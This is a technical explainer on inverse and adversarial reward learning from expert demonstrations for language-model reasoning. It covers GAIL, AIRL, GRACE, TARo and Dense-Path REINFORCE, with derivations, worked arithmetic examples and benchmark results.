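# Learning rewards for reasoning from expert demonstrations: inverse and adversarial methods for language models

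## From expert demonstrations to a learned reward

Inverse and adversarial methods for language-model reasoning train a model in two coupled steps. One step fits a reward function to expert demonstrations, and the other adjusts the model so that its output receives a higher reward. Researchers use these methods when they have many good solutions but no reliable way to grade new ones. The ideas come from simulated control and robotics, where recording a skilled performance is often easier than specifying what makes it skilled, and several groups have since applied them to large language models.

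A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before giving a final answer.

### One question, two solutions

Suppose an expert and a model are both asked for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 19. The expert pairs the numbers from the two ends (1 + 19, 3 + 17 and so on), which makes five pairs of 20, so the sum is 100. The model also gets 100, but its solution shares almost no text with the expert's, because it uses the rule that the first n odd numbers add up to n² and counts ten of them.

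In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever picks the actions. Here it is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The expert's output for the question is called a demonstration, and it may be the full reasoning trace or only the final answer, "100".

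Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the most direct way to use demonstrations, raises the average log-probability that the model gives to the demonstration's tokens. After SFT on this example, the model is more likely to start by pairing 1 with 19. The model's own n² solution is not in the loss, but it will tend to become less likely because probabilities must sum to one.

SFT has two known weaknesses here. First, as Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) note in *Escaping the Verifier*, the model conditions only on text from the dataset during training, but on its own generated text in use. After one mistake, it is in a context the demonstrations never covered. The second weakness appears when the demonstrations are final answers only. The probability that a reasoning model reaches a given answer is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it. The number of such chains is effectively unbounded,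 so SFT on the answer alone cannot optimise this probability.

Another approach is to use a verifier, a program or rule that checks whether an answer is correct. In this case it only has to compare a number with 100. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result as the reward. The model samples its own solutions, each correct one receives 1 and each wrong one 0, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. The n² solution and the pairing solution receive the same reward.

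Cai and colleagues call group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the dominant algorithm for this kind of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy samples four solutions and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network that earlier algorithms trained to supply one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the full objective, in which the advantage weights the ratio of each token's new probability to its old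 one. Clipping removes the gain from moving that ratio too far in one update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. If all four solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question don't change the policy.

RLVR requires a verifier, and Cai and colleagues list analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as work that lacks one. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) adds experimental protocols and literature reviews, which an expert may recognise as good at a glance without being able to turn that judgement into a scoring rule. Human preferences between pairs of outputs can replace the verifier, but collecting them is slow and expensive. A frozen language model can also grade outputs against a rubric, but Bou and colleagues warn that its grades can become brittle and exploitable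 once a policy optimises against them. Expert demonstrations, by comparison, often already exist.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its adversarial form

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which observed behaviour is near-optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns high reward under a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

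The problem has no unique answer. Ng and Russell characterised the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of ambiguity: many optimal policies can explain the same demonstrations, and many rewards can explain the same optimal policy.

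Maximum-entropy IRL deals with the ambiguity over policies by assuming that the expert produces each solution with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. One extra unit of reward therefore makes a solution about 2.7 times as likely. Learning the reward then becomes a maximum-likelihood problem similar to SFT, and under some conditions the two are the same.

This does not remove the ambiguity over rewards. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. For a chain of thought, this means that demonstrations alone cannot determine how much credit each token deserves. A reward for spotting the pairs and a reward for the final multiplication may fit the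 same expert equally well.

Early IRL algorithms were also slow, because many reran reinforcement learning each time the reward changed. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that, with no restriction on the reward, learning a reward and then training a policy on it reproduces the expert's distribution over states and actions exactly. This is useless in practice because the demonstrations are a finite sample. The policy would have to avoid every state and action missing from them, including the good n² solution in the running example.

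Their practical algorithm, GAIL, relaxes the exact-match requirement by using a discriminator, a model that learns to tell expert output from policy output. In the language-model systems, the discriminator is called a critic in RARO and a judge in RAL. GAIL samples from the current policy, updates the discriminator on those samples and the expert's, then updates the policy so that the discriminator classifies its output as the expert's, and repeats. Ho and Ermon showed that this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy and the expert, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

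GAIL was tested on nine physics-based control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on the harder simulated tasks, whatever the number of demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, the control-task counterpart of SFT, never exceeded 60% on a simulated humanoid, where GAIL matched the expert. Cloning did better on one task, a reaching arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations. But GAIL needed about as many interactions with the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert.

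### What an ideal discriminator measures

The link between a classifier and a reward takes a few lines of calculus. Fix a prompt and consider one possible output. The expert produces it with probability p_expert and the policy with probability p_policy. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that this output came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, with D high for the policy.) If the training data hold equal numbers of expert and policy outputs, the usual classification objective asks for the D that maximises

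p_expert · log D + p_policy · log(1 − D)

The derivative with respect to D is p_expert / D − p_policy / (1 − D). Setting it to zero gives p_expert · (1 − D) = p_policy · D, and therefore

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_policy)

The objective is concave in D, so this is a maximum. It is the first proposition in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the work that introduced this kind of contest for generating images and other data, and *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) goes through the same derivation step by step. Since 1 − D equals p_policy / (p_expert + p_policy), dividing one by the other cancels the denominators:

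log( D / (1 − D) ) = log( p_expert / p_policy )

The left side is the discriminator's log-odds. The right side is the logarithm of the density ratio, which is how many times as likely the output is under the expert as under the policy.

If the expert writes the pairing solution with probability 0.3 and the policy writes it with probability 0.1, then D = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are 1.10. If the probabilities are swapped, D falls to 0.25 and the log-odds to −1.10. If the probabilities are equal, D is 0.5 and the log-odds are zero.

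Real solutions run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, but only the ratio of the expert's probability to the model's matters, and the discriminator learns it from samples without computing either one. The method therefore works with a human expert, whose probabilities can't be computed. It also avoids the intractable sum over chains of thought, because the discriminator can compare final answers directly.

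The formula assumes an ideal setting with a discriminator of unlimited capacity, unlimited data and a fixed policy. Real datasets often have one demonstration per question, so the discriminator cannot estimate how often the expert gives a particular solution and has to generalise from features that expert outputs share. Unequal numbers of expert and policy examples matter less, because they shift every log-odds value by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean.

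When GRPO uses the log-odds as the reward, four sampled solutions with D of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 have rewards of 1.10, 0, 0 and −1.10, and so advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These advantages are the same whether all four answers are right or all four are wrong. A verifier would give four wrong answers the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them. A discriminator still ranks them, which can help on hard questions but may also push the policy towards whichever wrong answer most resembles the expert's.

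There is a further complication at the end of training. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 for every output and the reward is flat. Fu and colleagues make this their main complaint about GAIL, which leaves behind a good policy and no usable reward. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the policy's known probability π into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

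Here f is a learned function of the state and action, and the log-odds equal f − log π. At convergence the log-odds are zero, but f is not, because it equals the log-probability of the expert's action. Fu and colleagues then split f into a reward and a shaping term based on Φ. They let the reward depend only on the state, so that it describes the expert's goal more than the expert's actions.

To see whether it would still work under different conditions, the AIRL reward was learned on a simulated four-legged "ant" that could run normally, then tested after the ant's two front legs were shrunk and disabled. On the altered ant, a new policy trained on the AIRL reward scored 130.3, against 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had trained on the intact ant scored −58.8 and did not move forward. Without this change, the two methods performed about equally.

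On text, f in the unrestricted version of AIRL converges to a measure of how likely the expert is to write the next token. It therefore reflects correctness only to the extent that the expert tends to be correct, and Fu and colleagues found cases where this kind of reward merely encouraged mimicry.

AIRL also scores single actions, because a discriminator that judged whole trajectories overfitted easily and gave a poor learning signal. For language models, the same choice is one of reward granularity, and a reward may come once per trace (sparse), every few tokens (interval) or at every token (dense). A reward that remains informative after training can also be used for reranking, in which the model samples several outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reranking results are usually compared with pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled output solves.

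Adversarial rewards for text predate reasoning models. Shi and colleagues applied IRL to image captions and film reviews in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and *TextGAIL* (2020) adapted GAIL with a single reward per generated sequence. These systems aimed for fluent and varied text. One motive was that reinforcement learning, according to *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021), is better suited than supervised learning to tasks with many equally good outputs. Bou and colleagues note that this work did not test whether a learned reward could lead a model to exact answers.

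### What the expert provides

An expert in this literature can be a person or a trained model. In both control studies, the experts were policies that the researchers had trained on the true reward. The language-model work uses both kinds of expert. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses human-written solutions for school mathematics, language-model traces checked by doctors for medical questions, and language-model traces for a broad science benchmark. When the expert is a stronger model, the method amounts to a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's abilities to another.

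The systems differ more in how much of the expert's work they use. R-AIRL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues, takes full expert traces, so its discriminator can score the reasoning itself, token by token if needed. This requires written reasoning, but most human experts publish only their finished answers.

RARO (Cai and colleagues) and RAL (Bou and colleagues) use only the expert's final answers. The policy still produces a chain of thought, but the discriminator receives only the question and the answer, so useful reasoning has to emerge because it leads to answers that pass for the expert's. An answer can be a single number, a poem or a whole research abstract. Cai and colleagues have in mind material such as highly upvoted replies on question-and-answer sites, which are plentiful.

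A third group of methods uses a verifier as well as demonstrations. VARL, by Damani and colleagues, multiplies the discriminator's score by the verifier's output, so a wrong solution gets zero reward even if it resembles an expert's. AIRL-S, by Jin and colleagues, combines an adversarial reward for the reasoning with a right-or-wrong reward for the outcome. These methods still need a verifier, which learning from demonstrations was mainly meant to avoid, but they do not rely on the learned reward alone to enforce correctness.

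### Correct answers, sound steps, familiar style

A learned reward may track whether the final answer is correct, whether the steps are sound, or whether the text looks like the expert's. Four possible solutions to the odd-numbers question show how one can meet some of these criteria but not others.

| Solution | Answer correct | Steps sound | Reads like the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs of 20 make 100 | yes | yes | yes |
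| Ten odd numbers, and 10² = 100 | yes | yes | no |
| Four pairs of 20 make 100 | yes | no | yes |
| Five pairs of 20 make 90 | no | no | yes |

The third row has two errors that cancel. There are five pairs, not four, and four pairs would make 80. A verifier that checks the final number would pass the first three rows, while a careful teacher would pass only the first two. A discriminator that judges only phrasing would pass every row except the second.

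The discriminator's objective doesn't favor any one of these columns. It rewards separating two sources of text, which the discriminator can do using any feature that differs between them. Bou and colleagues name length, formatting and word choice as the obvious examples. A style shortcut is a feature like these that separates the sources without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the expert's solutions and 60% of the policy's are correct, and that 80% of the expert's solutions open with the words "We pair" against 10% of the policy's. Assume also that within each source the opening is independent of correctness. The log density ratio is then a sum of two terms. A correct answer contributes log(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 and a wrong one log(0.05/0.40) = −2.08. The expert's opening contributes log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08 and its absence log(0.20/0.90) = −1.50.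 A wrong solution with the expert's opening therefore scores 0 and a correct solution without it scores −1.04, so even an ideal discriminator ranks the wrong solution higher.

This need not last. The policy will soon pick up the opening, and once it uses "We pair" 80% of the time, that term drops to zero, leaving correctness as the deciding factor. Bou and colleagues argue that, if the judge is capable enough, this dynamic can act as a curriculum in which surface features lose their value as the policy matches them and the judge has to find deeper ones. Fanconi and colleagues, however, argue that labelling all expert text positive and all policy text negative encourages the judge to tell them apart by style, so they label some policy text positive.

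Even with a perfect curriculum, the policy can improve only so far, because correctness affects the reward only through the gap in accuracy between expert and policy. If the policy becomes as accurate as the expert, the correctness term disappears. If the policy is right 80% of the time and the expert only 60%, the term is −0.29 for a correct answer and 0.69 for a wrong one, so the ideal discriminator rewards mistakes. This is unlikely with a careful human expert and a weak model, but more likely when the demonstrations come from another language model, whose errors may not have been checked.

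Soundness is the hardest of the three to reach. A discriminator that receives full traces can, at least in principle, tell four pairs from five. If it receives only final answers, it gives the solution with two cancelling errors the same reward as the sound one.

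## GRACE: a step-by-step discriminator that guides decoding

GRACE was an early attempt to build a discriminator that judges reasoning one step at a time. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, trained a small model to score single steps, then used the scores to choose each next step while a larger language model wrote its solution. The discriminator never changes the larger model's weights. It only affects which of that model's candidate steps end up in the solution. The method is history now: it came before GRPO, and the largest model in its tests had 13 billion parameters. It is still a useful starting point because it had to settle what counts as a correct step when the only guide is an expert's solution. (An unrelated framework for explainable inverse reinforcement learning, *GRACE* (2025), has the same name.)

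Khalifa and colleagues developed GRACE after observing that language models often give a wrong step a higher probability than the right one. They show Meta's LLaMA-13B doing this after a correct partial solution to a school maths question. SFT doesn't reliably fix the problem because it can make other correct solutions less likely. Sampling many complete solutions and comparing them doesn't help much either if the model rarely samples the right step.

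### Labelling steps with a reference solution

Khalifa and colleagues needed examples of right and wrong steps to train the discriminator, and they wanted to avoid paying people to label them. They first sampled roughly 80,000 to 100,000 wrong solutions per task from a language model, since a solution with a wrong final answer must contain at least one wrong step. They also tried making errors by editing the reference solutions, but those errors were too easy to spot and didn't resemble the mistakes that models make.

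They then aligned each wrong solution with the reference solution using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to match up DNA or protein sequences of different lengths. They turned each step into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Pairing two steps adds a penalty that grows with the distance between their vectors, and leaving a step unpaired also adds a penalty. The algorithm finds the alignment with the lowest total penalty.

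Take the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 19 again. Suppose the reference has three steps: 10 / 2 = 5 pairs, 1 + 19 = 20 per pair, and 5 × 20 = 100. The model's solution has two: 10 / 2 = 5 pairs, and 5 × 20 = 90. The labelling procedure goes through the aligned steps in order:

- The first steps match because both give 5 after the equals sign, so the model's step joins the prefix, the part of the solution accepted so far.
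- The model skipped the reference's second step, so the procedure copies that step into the prefix.
- The last steps give 90 and 100, so the model's step counts as wrong. This produces one training example, made up of the question, the prefix, the right step and the wrong step. The procedure stops here, so no example starts from a wrong prefix.

If the model's solution has a step with no counterpart in the reference, the procedure labels that step wrong and pairs it with the next reference step, even if the unmatched step is valid. For the two tasks that involve no arithmetic, a separate language model checks whether the model's step and the reference step imply each other.

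In every training example, the right step comes from the reference and the wrong one from the language model. GRACE's discriminator is therefore close to the expert-versus-policy classifiers described above, except that the only policy steps it is trained on are supposed mistakes. It could still learn to give higher scores to steps written in the reference's style.

### The loss and the decoding rule

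The discriminator D takes a question q, a prefix r and a candidate step s, and returns a score between −1 and 1. For the i-th training example, let δᵢ be the score of the right step minus the score of the wrong one:

δᵢ = D(qᵢ, rᵢ, sᵢ⁺) − D(qᵢ, rᵢ, sᵢ⁻)

The training loss is a max-margin loss:

L = Σᵢ max(0, −δᵢ + ζ)

The margin ζ is 1 in the experiments. If the right step scores 0.8 and the wrong one −0.6, δ is 1.4 and the loss is zero. If they score 0.3 and 0.1, δ is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

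Khalifa and colleagues compared this max-margin loss with two others on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. GRACE reached 38.2% accuracy on held-out questions with the max-margin loss, 37.6% with a pairwise ranking loss, and only 16.8% with binary cross-entropy, which trains the discriminator to label each step correct or incorrect. Cross-entropy is also the objective used to estimate a density ratio, but they scored steps with the predicted probability, not the log-odds, so the result is weak evidence of how well a density ratio would have worked.

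The decoding rule comes from Bayes' theorem. The probability of a step, given that it is correct, is proportional to the probability that the language model writes it times the probability that such a step is correct. Khalifa and colleagues replace the second factor with exp(D), although nothing in a max-margin loss makes exp(D) a true probability. Taking logarithms and adding a weight β gives the score for each candidate:

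score(s) = (1 − β) · log p_LM(s | q, r) + β · D(q, r, s)

At β = 0.5, this score ranks steps exactly as the product does. The best β, found separately for each task, was between 0.5 and 0.8. At each point in a solution, the language model samples 10 or 20 candidate next steps, and GRACE adds the highest-scoring one to the prefix. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

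The discriminator can change which step is chosen, as in this GSM8K question. Marcus is half Leo's age and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26. How old is Leo? The first step finds Marcus's age, 26 − 5 = 21. Suppose the model then samples two candidates for the next step, with the illustrative probabilities and discriminator scores below. For GSM8K, β is 0.7.

| Candidate step | p_LM | 0.3 × log p_LM | D | 0.7 × D | Score |
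|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo is 21 / 2 = 10.5 | 0.50 | −0.21 | −0.6 | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| Leo is 21 × 2 = 42 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.8 | 0.56 | −0.13 |

The wrong step ranks first on likelihood alone, because the model is five times as likely to write it. Adding the discriminator's score puts the right step first when β is above about 0.53. In the actual experiment, a majority vote over ordinary samples scored 10.5 and GRACE scored 42.

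Because D stays between −1 and 1, its influence on decoding is limited. With β at 0.7, the largest possible gap in D can overturn a likelihood ratio of about 106 to 1, and with β at 0.5 only about 7 to 1. Accuracy rose as β increased from zero and then fell past a certain point, so the language model's likelihood still carried useful information.

### Results on six benchmarks

Four of the six benchmarks are maths word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith and MathQA-Gain, which has short Python programs as solutions. The other two are symbolic. One asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, and the other asks who holds which object after a series of swaps. Only GSM8K and MathQA-Gain come with step-by-step solutions, so the "expert" for the other four was another language model, GPT-3.5. It wrote the reference solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept those that reached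 the right answer.

The GRACE experiments used FLAN-T5-Large, a Google model with 778 million parameters, fine-tuned on each task, and LLaMA with only a few worked examples in its prompt. The discriminator has about 340 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for GRACE, for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and for self-consistency, which samples 20 or 40 solutions and takes the most common answer.

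| Task | Model | Greedy | Self-consistency | GRACE | GRACE + self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | FLAN-T5-Large | 26.9 | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| SVAMP | FLAN-T5-Large | 54.5 | 61.8 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
| MathQA-Gain | FLAN-T5-Large | 76.5 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Shuffled objects | FLAN-T5-Large | 78.7 | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-7B | 12.9 | 20.7 | 16.2 | 30.9 |
| SVAMP | LLaMA-7B | 32.8 | 52.4 | 49.7 | 55.6 |
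| MultiArith | LLaMA-7B | 54.0 | 78.9 | 84.9 | 94.6 |
| Shuffled objects | LLaMA-13B | 29.3 | 29.8 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Coin flip | LLaMA-13B | 62.7 | 65.5 | 77.7 | 78.3 |

GRACE beat greedy decoding in every comparison. It lost to self-consistency in two of the nine, LLaMA-7B on GSM8K and on SVAMP. Combining GRACE with self-consistency beat self-consistency alone in all nine, by 2.6 to 15.7 points. On the maths tasks, choosing among the sampled steps by likelihood alone (β = 0) mostly did about as well as greedy decoding and was far worse on MathQA-Gain. The gains therefore came from the discriminator rather than from having a pool of candidates.

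These comparisons don't equalise compute. GRACE samples 10 or 20 candidates at every step, so one solution takes roughly as much generated text as 10 or 20 ordinary solutions, and voting over many GRACE solutions multiplies that again. The absolute scores are also dated. LLaMA-7B reaches 30.9% on GSM8K with GRACE and self-consistency together, while *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 79.6%.

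Khalifa and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each partial solution on GSM8K was still correct. Its judgements agreed well with human labels on a sample of 280 (a macro F1 score of 89%). It judged 46.5% of partial solutions correct with greedy decoding, 51.0% with self-consistency and 53.5% with GRACE. A human annotator then checked the solutions to 200 questions that both GRACE and greedy decoding had answered correctly, and found major reasoning mistakes in 9% of the greedy solutions (18) and 5% of the GRACE solutions (10). This would support the idea that the reward follows sound reasoning, but a difference of eight solutions is small.

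The discriminator transferred unevenly to new tasks. It lost only 7% to 8% of its accuracy when trained on GSM8K and used on SVAMP or MultiArith, but 26.6% when trained on SVAMP, which has 432 training questions, and used on MultiArith.

Khalifa and colleagues list three limits:

- Sampling and scoring candidate steps makes decoding slower.
- GRACE can't choose a step that the language model never samples. LLaMA-13B's result on shuffled objects is probably a case of this, since 34.4% is barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing.
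- The alignment needs a full step-by-step reference solution, and a final answer is not enough.

The GRACE paper suggested using the same alignment to produce a reward for training the language model, which would have made GRACE the kind of method the later systems use.

### TARo and pairs of steps

Later work moved towards pairs of right and wrong steps that don't depend on an expert's text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several ways to build them, such as tree search or asking a stronger model to judge each step. The most relevant method here is Step-DPO, for which Lai and colleagues collected a model's wrong solutions to maths problems with known answers and had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step in each. They then had the same model continue many times from just before that step, kept the continuations that reached the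 right answer, and used the first step of one as the correct step. GPT-4 or a person could also filter out continuations that reached the right answer but relied on a bad step.

| | GRACE | Step-DPO data |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right step | Reference solution | The model itself |
| Source of the wrong step | The model | The model |
| How errors are found | Alignment with the reference | GPT-4 or a person |
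| What it needs | Full written solutions | Final answers and an error-finder |

Since both steps come from the same model, style is much less useful for telling them apart. Lai and colleagues also found that the model's own steps made better training data. Training directly on them raised Qwen2-7B's score on the MATH benchmark from 54.8% to 55.8%, compared with 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps. The researchers attribute the gap to GPT-4's steps being improbable under the model and so harder to learn. The gap is less than one point, but it suggests that an expert's wording can make training less effective.

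Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TARo*, used about 10,000 of these pairs to train a reward model that steers decoding. The reward for a step is the sum of the log-probabilities that the reward model gives its tokens, and training raises this sum for right steps relative to wrong ones. During decoding, the reward model and a frozen base model each produce logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, and the system mixes them:

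guided logits = (1 − αₜ) · base logits + αₜ · reward logits

This rule has the same form as GRACE's, but it works on single tokens and its weight αₜ changes at every token. A small network called a router sets αₜ from the two sets of logits.

Rai and colleagues tested TARo on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% alone, 49.2% with a fixed equal mix, and 54.4% with TARo. Much of that gain probably comes from the reward model's own ability, because it started as a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size and scored 47.2% alone. The Qwen-2.5 result is a better test because the reward model had only 0.5 billion parameters and scored 24.2% alone. TARo still raised the 3-billion-parameter base model from 60.8% to 64.8%, while the fixed mix lowered it to 56.4%.

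TARo lowered Qwen's scores on other subjects, from 11.8% to 9.8% on a medical exam benchmark and from 33.6% to 21.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. It raised Llama's scores on the same two tests by 0.2 and 3.5 points.

Rai and colleagues also found that the reward model most influenced tokens such as "Step", "cases", "compute" and "determine", while the base model had more influence on words from the question, such as "students" and "profit". They interpreted this as the reward model guiding the reasoning and the base model handling the details of the problem. The pattern would also be consistent with the reward model having mainly learned the format of a step-by-step solution.

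## Token rewards from the ratio of two models' likelihoods

GRACE and TARo both need a separate model trained to score steps. Reusing models that SFT has already produced avoids this training. An ideal discriminator measures a log density ratio, and a model fine-tuned on the expert's demonstrations estimates the expert's probability. The log-ratio of two models' probabilities can therefore serve as the reward at every token.

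The idea comes from control. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) first clones the expert's behaviour, then uses the log-ratio between the cloned policy and a prior policy as a fixed reward for further training. Watson et al. call this reward coherent because the cloned policy is already optimal for it, as long as training also penalises distance from the prior. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses the same reward to fine-tune large robot-control models.

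### SFT as inverse Q-learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that ordinary SFT already learns a reward for every token. Their proof uses inverse Q-learning, an IRL method that searches for a single function Q instead of a separate reward and policy. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from writing token a in state s. The argument has four steps:

1. Treat the model's logits as Q. Define the value of a state as V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). The usual conversion from logits to probabilities then reads log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
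2. Recover the reward from Q. A token's Q-value is its own reward plus the value of the state it leads to, so r(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). This assumes no discount on later rewards. It also relies on the fact that adding a given token always leads to the same next state.
3. Write down the objective of inverse Q-learning, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the value of the starting state: J(Q) = E[ Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) ] − E[ V(s₀) ].
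4. Add and subtract V(sₜ) inside the sum. The values of all intermediate states cancel, the final state has value zero, and V(s₀) cancels against the last term. What remains is J(Q) = E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], the SFT objective.

SFT and inverse Q-learning are equivalent only when inverse Q-learning puts no penalty on the reward. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy, but that proof requires a strongly convex penalty, so it doesn't cover the case where the two methods are equivalent. The equivalence also adds no information to the model, because the same training run produces the same weights under either description.

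Other work supports the general link. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou et al., 2025) shows that the standard non-adversarial IRL methods all maximise the likelihood of expert behaviour, directly or indirectly. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2025) connects SFT to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It starts from an objective that matches the expert's distribution while penalising distance from the base model, and shows that one choice of distance reduces this objective to SFT. In both SFT and DPO, the implicit reward is a multiple of log(π / π_ref) plus a difference of state values, where π_ref is the base model.

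In this derivation the base model's log-probability becomes a constant, so nothing in the SFT gradient keeps the model near its starting point. Wang and colleagues compensated with a smaller SFT learning rate, which raised one instruction-following win rate, measured after DPO training, from 15.6% to 21.5%.

### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Combining the first two steps of the proof gives

log π_SFT(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

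The difference in V is a shaping term of the kind that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the SFT model's log-probabilities could serve as token rewards. But a log-probability is never positive. Each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, and a policy trained on this reward learns to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a reference model:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s)

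Here π_ref is a checkpoint saved halfway through the same SFT run. If a token's probability is 0.3 at the checkpoint and 0.6 at the end, its reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the reward is zero.

The subtraction fixes the length problem, but the shaping result does not cover it. By the same argument, the checkpoint's log-probability contains an implicit reward of its own, so a policy that maximises the difference may not be optimal for the reward that explains the expert.

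Li and colleagues call their training method Dense-Path REINFORCE. REINFORCE is one of the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, and it works without a second network to estimate values. The method has three stages:

- Fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, save the halfway checkpoint, and freeze both models.
- Start the policy from the SFT model, sample a response to each prompt, and compute r̂ for every token.
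- Give each token a return, the sum of r̂ from that token to the end, and raise or lower the token's log-probability in proportion to its return.

Suppose a three-token response has rewards of 0.2, −1.0 and 0.1. The returns are −0.7, −0.9 and 0.1, so the last token isn't penalised for the bad one before it. A sparse version of the method assigns the total reward to the last token, which gives every token a return of −0.7.

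These two versions have the same expected gradient. Their returns differ only by the rewards of earlier tokens, which are already fixed when the model generates the next one. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting any function of the current state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Apart from clipping and similar implementation details, dense rewards can therefore help only by making the updates less noisy.

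### Results on instruction following

Both SFT and reinforcement learning used 100,000 prompts from the Open-Orca dataset, whose demonstrations come from language models. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of its SFT starting point on three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, counting ties as half a win. MT-Bench instead scores multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

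| Base model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, Dense-Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 5.74 | 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 6.83 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 5.23 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 5.32 | 5.54 |

Dense-Path REINFORCE also had a higher win rate than the sparse version in all twelve comparisons. The gap was 0.6 to 5.8 points on three of the models and 10.9 to 14.4 points on Mistral, where the sparse version lost to SFT. Removing the checkpoint from the reward lowered win rates to between 40.3% and 50.6%. Checkpoints from around the middle of SFT worked best. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier checkpoint inflates the rewards, and a later one is so close to the final model that little signal remains.

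None of these benchmarks tests whether an answer is correct. The only evidence on mathematics is one worked example, in which Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and the problem is to find her pay for 45 hours. The researchers took a correct solution (400 + 60 = 460) and changed the overtime multiplier to 2.2, which gives 510. The reward fell sharply at the wrong digit and barely changed on most other tokens.

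This error is easy to catch because 2.2 contradicts a number in the question. Even a model that has only learned to copy numbers accurately would assign 2.2 a low probability. The policy's own errors are harder to catch, since the policy starts as the SFT model and tends to make mistakes to which that model assigns fairly high probability.

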